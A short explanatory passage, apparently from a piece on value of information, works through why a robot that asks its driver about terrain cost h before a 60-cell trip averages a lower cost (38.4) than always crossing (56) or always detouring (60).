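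Asking the driver often leads to a lower cost than always detouring or always crossing. If the robot could learn h before setting out on the 60-cell map, it would cross when h is 5, 10, 15 or 20 and detour when h is 70. Its average cost would be 38.4, compared with 56 for always crossing and 60 for always detouring. One answer would therefore save the equivalent of about 18 cells of driving on average for this trip, and more if the robot will meet rock again.
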